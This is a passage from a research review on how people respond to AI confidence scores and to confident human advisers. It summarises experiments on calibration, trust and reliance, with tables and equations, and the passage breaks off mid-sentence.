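In the income task, displaying a score clearly raised the switch rate when the score was above 80% and made little difference when it was between 50% and 80%. Rechkemmer and Yin also divided their scores at 80%. If people responded to a given score in the same way in both tasks, the high-score groups in their study should have switched noticeably more often than the low-score groups. In the second phase, the difference was only about one percentage point. Comparison with other scores would explain this, because a score of 85% is above average for someone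 who has also seen 55% and below average for someone who has seen only scores above 80%.

The studies' results correspond more closely to the range of scores participants saw than to the number of performance indicators. Participants in the memory, handwriting and income studies saw both low and high levels of confidence. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, pilots with a changing confidence display also saw both, and they had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability.

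This explanation was also made after the fact, and it does not fit all the results. If people judged scores only against others from the same model, the high-score groups should not have reported higher beliefs, but they did. Anchoring could explain those higher beliefs, but then belief and behaviour need separate explanations. The income and speed-dating studies also differed in several other ways. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every case, which could have taught people that high scores were worth following, and they paid for every correct answer. Rechkemmer and Yin gave no feedback on single cases and paid a bonus for one case chosen at random.

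Zhang and colleagues' data might allow a small test of how accuracy figures affect people's response to scores when the range of scores is held constant. Participants heard how many of the last ten practice cases the model had got right, and this number would have varied by chance. A model that is right 75% of the time gets at least five out of ten right in 98% of samples, so different people may have heard anything from 50% to 100%. If a poor accuracy figure makes people discount scores, those who heard a low number should have responded less to the scores, at least in the early test cases. But only 36 people saw scores, so this analysis could detect only a large difference.

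A new experiment could separate the two explanations by showing an accuracy figure to only some participants and, within each group, showing some people a wide range of scores and others only low or only high ones. If accuracy figures weaken the effect of scores on switching, removing them should strengthen that effect whichever range people see. If the narrow range is the reason, people who see a wide range should follow high scores more often even with an accuracy figure, and scores should have little effect on people who see a narrow range even without one.

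The narrow-range half of this experiment would need many participants. Suppose high scores raise switching by 0.3 standard deviations when shown alone and by 0.1 when shown beside an accuracy figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.2 difference, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or over 3,100 in total. Rechkemmer and Yin's study had 1,224. The wide-range half could be much smaller, because researchers can compare each person's choices at high and low scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with 72 people.

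## Confident human advisers whose track record is known or unknown

No group in the speed-dating experiment saw a confidence score alone, but psychologists have made a similar comparison with human advisers. Some listeners learned how often a confident adviser had been right, while others knew only how confident the adviser was.

Much of this work concerns the confidence heuristic, by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) proposed this idea in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. The assumption is reasonable if confident people are more accurate, but Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the link between confidence and accuracy can be weak or absent.

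### Two forecasters with the same record

In three experiments by Price and Stone, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser was overconfident, with estimates 15 percentage points further from 50% in the same direction. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Both were right on 18 of 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, two thirds of the students would rather have hired the extreme adviser.

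Confidence mattered even though the two advisers had identical records and the students received feedback on their performance. But the students may have miscounted the advisers' correct judgments. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence influenced how many correct judgments students thought that adviser had made. The speed-dating participants were less likely to make this mistake because the model's observed accuracy stayed on the screen after they learned it.

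Preferring the extreme adviser is also less foolish than it sounds. If an adviser is right in a share $p$ of cases and always states a confidence of $q$, the average gap between forecast and outcome is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p-(2p-1)q.$$

If an adviser is right more than half the time, the average gap between stated confidence and outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong) shrinks as stated confidence rises. For advisers who are right 75% of the time, the gap is 37.5 points at a stated confidence of 75% and 30 points at 90%. Squaring each gap before averaging penalises large misses more heavily and reverses the ranking, giving 0.19 for the adviser who states 75% and 0.21 for the one who states 90%. But a student who simply noticed which adviser came closer would have picked the more extreme one on 18 of the 24 stocks. Sah and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of the result, and note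 that the students apparently had no money at stake.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard are more drawn to the extreme adviser. The newer paper also reports that advisers can appear more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. If the same holds for machines, a model with scores from 55% to 95% might seem more expert to users than one whose scores are all above 80%.

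A large replication supports the basic heuristic. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts persuade people more when they sound uncertain. *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of their experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not find this effect. Certainty made the recommendation slightly more persuasive overall (d = 0.18, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.36).

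### Witnesses who turned out to be wrong

Price and Stone's advisers had equally good records, so their experiments could not show what happens when a confident person is exposed as wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with mock jurors. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also wrongly claimed that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

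*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the testimony contained no error, and less credible when it did. The uncertain witness who made an error was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as the confident witness who made none. But only about a dozen students saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between those two.

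In the second experiment, 103 people judged a confident and an uncertain witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

In *The benefits of knowing what you know*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence of how well it matches the speaker's accuracy. The researchers use "calibration" to mean being confident when right and unsure when wrong. In AI terminology, this is closer to a score that separates right answers from wrong ones than to a calibrated score.

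*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) repeated one of the 2008 experiments online and added a variant. Two witnesses disagreed about who had caused an accident but identified the same man as a passenger. One was sure of everything, and the other was unsure only about the passenger. Participants chose which account to believe three times, as they learned more. The table shows the share who believed the confident witness.

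| What participants had learned | Both witnesses wrong about the passenger (108 people) | Both witnesses right about the passenger (109 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how confident each witness was | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| How good the evidence for it had been | 63% (strong: the passenger had an identical twin) | 49% (weak: the witnesses could not see his face) |

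After the error, the confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the cautious witness's rose slightly, from 3.79 to 4.10. The cautious witness had also picked the wrong man, but had been unsure of that identification. News of the twin restored the confident witness's credibility only to 4.07, whereas in the 2008 experiment it had recovered fully.

People also need spare attention to judge whether a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on preschoolers' trust in speakers, describes an experiment in which adults preferred a witness who had been unsure when she was wrong over one who was always confident. Adults who were distracted relied on the always confident witness, as five- and six-year-olds did.

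### Free, costly and missing feedback

Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants, over 90% of them students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges. Good estimates earned tickets for a $100 prize draw. A fictional adviser, who supposedly had access to full-body pictures, then named one range and a level of confidence, and participants could revise their estimates.

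Each participant had one adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident and got either all or none of the first five photos right. In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those photos. In the second, which had 377 people and only five photos, one group received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, another could buy it, and a third received none. At the end, participants rated their adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability. The table gives the average ratings from people who had free feedback.

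| Adviser's confidence | Correct on the first five photos | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 5 | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| About 30% | 5 | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| About 30% | 0 | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| About 95% | 0 | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most, but in both experiments people judged a wrong adviser significantly more harshly if the adviser was confident. Caution lowered people's opinion of an accurate adviser much less, and the effect was significant only in the first experiment. This was so even though the cautious adviser's confidence was far too low, since someone with a 30% chance of being right each time would get five out of five only about twice in a thousand attempts. People apparently mind overclaiming more than underclaiming.

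The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Holstein and colleagues later used for house prices.

| Feedback in the second experiment | People | Movement towards confident adviser | Movement towards cautious adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 | .20 |
| For sale | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 | .011 |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 | .003 |

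This result gives uncertain support to the idea that confidence counts for more when people know nothing else about performance. Judging by the published F statistics, confidence moved people 0.24 further without feedback than with free feedback, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.50. The credibility ratings are firmer evidence. Confident advisers scored 0.34 points above cautious ones without feedback and 0.22 points below them with free feedback, a change much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

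People without feedback may have taken the advisers at their word. An adviser who is 30% sure that the true weight lies within a ten-pound range implies a 70% chance that it lies outside. Anyone who believes both advisers should therefore move their estimate further towards the one who is 95% sure, even without using a heuristic.

The result also bears on the speed-dating experiment, where each person saw only low or only high scores and the scores had little effect on switching. Each weight adviser also stayed within a narrow range, either 25–35% or 85–100%, yet people without feedback still responded to the advisers' confidence, so a narrow range is not enough to make a confidence figure ineffective. But the two kinds of adviser were 65 points apart on average, compared with perhaps 25 points for the low and high speed-dating scores, so the narrow range could still have hidden a weaker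 effect in the speed-dating experiment.

People could buy feedback for one ticket per photo, half the most that a photo could earn. Of those with a cautious adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Yet people stood to lose more by trusting a wrong adviser who was confident. Under the prize rules, someone who put 95% on a wrong range lost 0.9 of a ticket, while someone who put 30% on it lost 0.09. Perhaps people assumed that confident advisers were seldom wrong.

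Participants who never bought feedback moved much further towards confident advisers than towards cautious ones (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers moved about equally far towards both (0.67 and 0.68). Because participants chose whether to buy, this gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups, not just what the buyers learned.

### A person's claim and a machine's score

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to expect these results to carry over to machines. In the study, over 1,100 crowdworkers received equivalent suggestions from an AI or other people. Whether they heeded the advice depended on their beliefs about how well humans and AI perform the task, but when they did heed it, they used both kinds similarly.

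People may be less inclined to blame an AI than a human adviser for a confident error. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confident speakers put their reputation at stake, which gives listeners a reason to believe them and to hold errors against them. In their experiments, people followed advice because the adviser was either confident or competent, then learned that it was wrong. They lost more trust in the adviser they had followed for confidence. A classifier has no reputation to protect, and a user who reads its score as a measurement may attribute an error to bad luck or poor data rather than overclaiming.

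Overconfident people can escape blame if they never put their confidence into words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task. The confident candidate either stated in writing that he had done better than most or showed confidence through posture and voice on video. In both cases, nearly 70% chose him at first. After learning that both candidates had performed below average, only 40% chose the one who had made the written claim, but 67% still chose the one on video. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since a confident posture contains no specific claim that a poor result can disprove.

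An AI confidence score shown on screen is as explicit as a person's written claim to have done better than most. A below-average result refutes that claim, but a single wrong prediction doesn't refute the confidence score, because one in ten predictions with a calibrated score of 90% should be wrong.

Rechkemmer and Yin's participants learned the model's results on 20 cases. If they had blamed it for overclaiming, as people blamed the human advisers, high confidence scores should have lowered their self-reported trust in a model that got only 11 right, but the scores had no detectable effect on that trust. That model was still right more often than not, while the inaccurate weight advisers were wrong every time, so the difference may come from the size of the failure rather than from the adviser being a machine.

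Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that human advisers may knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit, and that some published evidence supports this expectation. Listeners therefore have a reason to discount a person's confidence. That reason doesn't apply to a classifier's softmax calculation, which has no motives, although the company selling the system still decides how to present the result.

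## How users learn whether a score can be believed

A confidence score may mislead because a seller exaggerated it or because nobody calibrated the network. Either way, the user can't tell from the score itself, because 80% looks the same whether such predictions are right 80% of the time or 60%. To find out, the user has to compare many scores with the right answers, which sometimes arrive late or never.

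### Scores that are ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice miscalibration when they never see the right answers. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. People working alone got about 65% of the photos right. The AI got 70% right in all three groups, but the researchers set its average confidence at 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten photos, participants said whether the AI seemed underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then did 30 more.

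Only 12 of the 42 people using the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 using the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Guessing at random among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the scores were about right. They had little chance of finding out otherwise, because they could check the AI's answers only against their own, which were wrong a third of the time.

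In a second experiment, another 126 people began by reading a page that stated whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They had to stay on the page for ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. They then learned the right answer after each of the ten practice photos, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. The 30 main photos again came without feedback.

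| AI's average score | Help? | Recognised the miscalibration | Adoption of advice | Misuse (accepting wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 12 of 42 | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 11 of 42 | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32 of 42 | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
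| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31 of 42 | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The three rates must have different denominators, because someone who rejects 73% of correct advice and accepts 28% of wrong advice cannot adopt 57% of all advice. The rates are still useful for comparing groups. Without help, people accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Both groups improved their accuracy much less than the group with calibrated scores.

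Someone who always followed this AI would have gained only about five points, the difference between its accuracy and their own. All six groups gained more than that, so even people who saw miscalibrated scores must have followed the AI more readily when it was right, though the miscalibration made them less selective.

With help, about three quarters of people recognised the miscalibration. The other quarter answered the question wrongly, even though they had just read and confirmed the answer. Feedback on the ten practice photos can't have helped much, because the AI got seven right, and an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy, a user would need to check about 140 cases. A 20-point gap would take about 36 cases, and a 30-point gap about 16.

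Telling people that their AI was overconfident or underconfident did not solve the problem. People who had read that their AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice than people who had not been told, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy gain barely changed (p = .62). People who had read that their AI was underconfident should have followed its advice more often, but the small increase could easily be due to chance (p = .39). Both groups rated the accuracy of the AI's predictions as less trustworthy than the group with a calibrated AI did, although all three AIs were equally accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people see overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill, as they would in a colleague.

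The example in the warning may have made things worse for users of the overconfident AI. It described an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap of 20 points, but the real AI's gap was 10. A user who took 20 points off a score of 80% would get 60%, which is worse than most people's own accuracy, and would stop following an AI that was slightly more accurate than they were. This can't explain the underconfident group's behaviour, because their example implied that they should add 20 points.

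### Labels that happened to be right or wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of miscalibration. In the study, 184 people worked through 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% on their own. Final answers were 20 percentage points more accurate than first answers when the AI's confidence was "calibrated", but only two points more accurate when it was "miscalibrated".

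The researchers used "calibrated" in an unusual way, to describe single pieces of advice. They called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes give miscalibrated advice, because it will sometimes be wrong with high confidence. Every participant used the same AI throughout, so the experiment compares cases where the AI's confidence label happened to match whether it was right with cases where it didn't.

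The two measures of bias show this. When people started with the correct answer and the AI was wrong, the odds of giving in, relative to holding firm, were 0.14 for calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice. They were also 0.14 for low confidence and 0.46 for high confidence, because wrong advice counts as calibrated when its confidence is low. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the odds of rejecting the advice, relative to accepting it, were 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice. So people mostly accepted correct advice labelled high confidence and mostly rejected correct advice labelled low confidence.

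The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are reliable. Of the 15 labels that were high or low, eight pointed the right way and seven the wrong way. The researchers did not tell participants this or show them the right answers.

Fregosi and colleagues think participants may nevertheless have sensed the mismatch, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, p = .002). But participants rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87). If a slightly larger share of the calibrated advice was labelled high-confidence, it would have been rated more useful even if nobody had sensed the mismatch. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles.

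### Learning from coloured dots

People do much better when they see the right answer every time and the scores are clearly informative. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people completed 50 rounds of a task. In each round, they watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the result at once and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful information.

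The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, and only the scores differed. The middle columns of the table give the score in the centre of each distribution.

| Condition | Typical score when the AI is right | Typical score when it is wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
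| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and ended up about as accurate as those in the standard condition. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

To explain how people do this, Li and Steyvers built a model in which the user translates each score into a belief of their own. If $c_t$ is the score in round $t$ and $v_t$ is the user's belief that the AI is right, then

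$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}=b_t+w_t\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}.$$

Both sides of the equation are in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero, higher percentages are positive and lower ones are negative. Baseline trust, $b_t$, alone determines the belief at a score of 50%, because the last term is then zero. The weight $w_t$ is sensitivity to confidence. A user with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes every score at face value, one with $w=0$ ignores scores, and one with a negative $w$ believes the AI less when its score is higher.

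After each round, the user compares the belief with the result, where $g_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

$$\delta_t=g_t-v_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha_b\,\delta_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_w\,\delta_t\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}.$$

The surprise $\delta_t$ is large when a result contradicts a firm belief. The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ control how much the user updates in response, and each has one value for rounds when the AI was right and another for rounds when it was wrong. A score of 50% changes only baseline trust, because its log-odds are zero, while an extreme score can also change sensitivity a lot.

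On average, people started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$. The table shows two rounds for a user who starts with these values, using the learning rates the researchers estimated for the overconfident AI.

| | $b$ | $w$ | Belief at a score of 50% | Belief at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 65% | 89% |
| After a wrong answer with a score of 90% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 55% | 82% |
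| After a correct answer with a score of 90% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 56% | 88% |

The confident mistake mainly reduces the user's baseline trust, and the confident success mainly raises their sensitivity to the score. After both, the user believes a score of 90% almost as much as before but a score of 50% much less. This change is appropriate if the AI's wrong answers typically have scores of around 50%.

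By round 50, average sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the first three conditions. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. At these averages, the cut-off above which people would believe the overconfident AI was a score of about 66%, up from about 30% at the start. The best cut-off was about 75%, so people had corrected most of the bias. For the underconfident AI, the cut-off stayed close to 30%, which was already nearly right, and people mainly learned to respond more strongly to small differences between scores.

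Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people who saw them still judged at most 60% of cases correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who succeeded ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to trust low scores more than high ones. Those who failed had also started out believing high scores, but their sensitivity ended at about zero, and they seem to have concluded that the scores meant nothing.

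The AI's pattern was unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew it could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from the score alone. Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated, since its predictions at a displayed score of 60% were right about 96% of the time. A pattern is quick to learn when the scores for right and wrong answers overlap so little. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, and they could not profit from trusting or distrusting the AI every time, because it was right exactly half the time.

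### After a run of confident mistakes

An AI's confidence scores can also be reliable for a while and then become unreliable. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, simulated this with a question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on that judgement. They then learned the result and won or lost the amount they bet.

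On normal questions, the system was right 70% of the time, with scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer with a score above 55% was therefore correct. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers with scores above 70%, and another saw five correct answers with scores below 40%. Both groups then had 45 more normal questions. A control group had normal questions throughout.

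The confident mistakes reduced the average bet from seven cents to five, and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%. Underconfident correct answers lowered bets less, but the two kinds of miscalibration had similar effects on earnings. After the interruption, people earned about 4.0 cents per question if they had seen confident mistakes and 4.2 if they had seen underconfident correct answers, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

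Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the system. Strictly, it measures people's confidence in their own judgement of the system, since someone sure that an answer was wrong could bet ten cents against it. A smaller bet therefore means that people felt less able to tell from the score whether the answer was right, which is closely related to whether they believed the score.

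Another experiment varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows the results for the last 20 questions, which followed at least 20 normal ones, and the total earnings from question 19 onwards.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
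| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

People who had seen five mistakes were again using the scores to judge the system almost as well as the control group, but they were still less willing to rely on their judgment and bet 1.5 cents less per question. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent they bet, so the smaller bets cost them about 1.2 cents per question.

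Some caution was reasonable at first. In the first ten questions, no answer with a high score was wrong, but then five in a row were. Participants had no sign that the problem was over. But by the end, they would typically have seen about 29 correct answers with scores above 55% and only those five mistakes, so a high score still deserved a lot of trust. Mock jurors made a similar judgement when a confident witness lost more credibility than a cautious one after a single error.

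When the confident mistakes occurred only in maths questions or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. People partly learned where the scores were unreliable, but also became warier of the system as a whole.

It is unknown how long the distrust would last in ordinary use. The average session took less than seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

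### When the classifiers also differ in accuracy

The city and dots experiments held accuracy constant to isolate the effect of the scores. In real systems, a less accurate model may also have worse scores. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each of 135 participants sorted 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories with the help of one classifier and learned the right answer every time. About half saw only the classifier's top choice. The rest saw its confidence in all 16 categories, displayed in shades of green.

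| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate as people | +41% | No significant effect |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people switched 20% of the time without seeing the confidence score, these changes would raise the rate to about 28% for the weakest classifier and lower it to about 15% for the strongest.

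Displaying confidence thus made people change their answers more for the weakest classifier. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that calibration explains this. The weakest classifier had the largest calibration error, so people may have abandoned correct answers because of its scores. The strongest classifier's scores matched its accuracy more closely, so people who were sure of their own answer could see when its confidence was low and ignore it. Without scores, they may have followed it because it was usually right.

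The experiment could not test this, as the researchers acknowledge, because accuracy and calibration changed together. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have prompted some of the switching. The results are also less certain than they look, because the 95% interval for the weakest classifier, from 42% to 73%, is about as narrow as if each of some 9,000 decisions had come from a different person. The decisions came from 47 people, and some people switch far more readily than others. If that variation is large, an interval that accounted for it could easily include zero.

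In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), researchers connected with the US Air Force varied confidence and accuracy separately as participants worked with several image classifiers in turn. The effect of accuracy depended on confidence. When a classifier combined high confidence with low accuracy, participants in most cases trusted it less, performed worse and took longer to decide. According to a summary of this work in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), confidence matters less when a classifier performs well, and people turn to confidence scores once performance drops.

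Harris and colleagues kept accuracy constant and varied the kind of mistake. In each of five rounds, 130 people had 18 seconds to check 15 labelled pictures of animals, five of which were labelled wrongly. A yellow border, meaning low confidence, marked every mistake. Half the participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs, which the classifier was supposed to recognise, while the other half saw mistakes on other animals, such as squirrels. The second group found the classifier's workings clearer but corrected slightly fewer mistakes (4.25 against 4.57 out of five).

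Users who learn that a score is informative don't always rely on it. Some participants worked out that the yellow borders marked the mistakes and checked only those pictures. Others noticed the same pattern but still checked every picture, including one who wrote that the pattern "still didn't fill me with confidence".

People notice the difference between useful and useless confidence displays. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) analysed written comments from 130 people who had done a similar task. One classifier showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong, and the other's confidence matched its accuracy better. Comments that the classifier was accurate when it was confident were 430% more common among users of the second. But the researchers compared raw counts of comments without a statistical test, so the exact figure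 means little.

### Scores adjusted to suit the reader

If people misread probabilities, a designer could change the scores so that people's reading of them comes out right. Nizri and colleagues tried this using prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks. According to the theory, people treat a reported probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

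With $\gamma=0.71$, a value from a survey of Americans, a reported 90% feels like about 79% and a reported 10% feels like about 17%. The researchers deliberately made calibrated scores too extreme by applying an approximate inverse of this function, which turns 80% into about 94% and 20% into about 13%.

In one task, 150 people saw a rain forecast and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. In both tasks, decisions followed the adjusted scores significantly more closely than the calibrated ones, but trust ratings did not differ.

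The measure was the correlation between predictions and decisions, which favours extreme scores. If people's decisions vary somewhat at random, predictions that range more widely will correlate with them better, even if people respond to each percentage point in the same way. A higher correlation also doesn't mean that the decisions were better.

The lack of an effect from calibration is easier to interpret, because the uncalibrated scores were off by an average of only nine points for rain and six for loans, far too little for anyone to detect in 20 cases. Twenty cases were enough, however, for people to respond to a more serious fault. One group saw probabilities like the calibrated ones, but the researchers had drawn the outcomes at random, so the scores did not predict them. That group followed the predictions significantly less closely and gave the lowest trust ratings.

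In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model of how people use advice and concluded that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve people's final answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this work did not examine how people react over time. The benefit might last only until users encounter a few confident mistakes.

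Scores can also change how people judge their own certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a classifier that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. One group saw the classifier's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated scores, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the classifier's answers. Only the first group's estimates became better calibrated, mainly because people gave fewer extreme ones. The calibrated scores were right for the classifier, but a novice who is correct about 70% of the time would be overconfident if they copied its certainty.

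### Discounting a score or learning to read it

In terms of the dots model, experience can change a user's baseline trust, their sensitivity to the score, or both. A user whose baseline trust falls believes every prediction less, while one who loses sensitivity stops distinguishing between high and low scores. A user who gains sensitivity makes more use of the score, even if its numbers are wrong.

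Sensitivity can grow only if users see which predictions were right. An overall accuracy figure, such as the summary in the speed-dating experiment, combines predictions with high and low scores. It can show that a model is less accurate than its scores suggest, but not whether predictions with high scores are right more often than those with low scores. It therefore gives users a reason to follow the model more or less in general, but no reason to follow it more when the score is high.

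Feedback on each case can teach users whether to believe the scores, but often slowly. Suppose predictions with high scores are right 90% of the time and those with low scores 60% of the time. A user who sees equal numbers of both needs about 63 cases in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. If the rates are 80% and 60%, the user needs about 160. In the dots task, where right and wrong answers had very different scores, users could see the pattern after a few cases.

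People use scores before they have this evidence. Participants in the dots experiment believed high scores more from the start, and those who solved logic puzzles followed the labels without any sign that the labels were reliable. Experience with ordinary scores is therefore more likely to reduce trust than to create it. Users easily notice a few confident mistakes in a row, but they can miss a steady error of ten points for more than a hundred cases.

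## Explanations, visible evidence and the user's own judgement

Users who never learn the right answers can still judge an AI system by looking at its reasons, reading the evidence behind its answer, or comparing that answer with their own. In several experiments where users had these cues, the confidence score made little or no measurable difference. Users may have ignored the score, or it may have added no new information. The experiments may also have had too few participants to detect an effect.

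### An explanation that contains the score

After testing confidence scores on the income task, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with nine new people. Instead of a score, these participants saw a bar chart of how much each of the eight attributes contributed to the model's prediction. Orange bars counted towards an income above $50,000 and blue bars counted against it. Another bar showed the starting point for an average person.

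In principle, a user can work out the model's confidence from such a chart. In a common version of the method, the starting point $\phi_0$ and the eight contributions $\phi_i$ add up to the log-odds of a high income:

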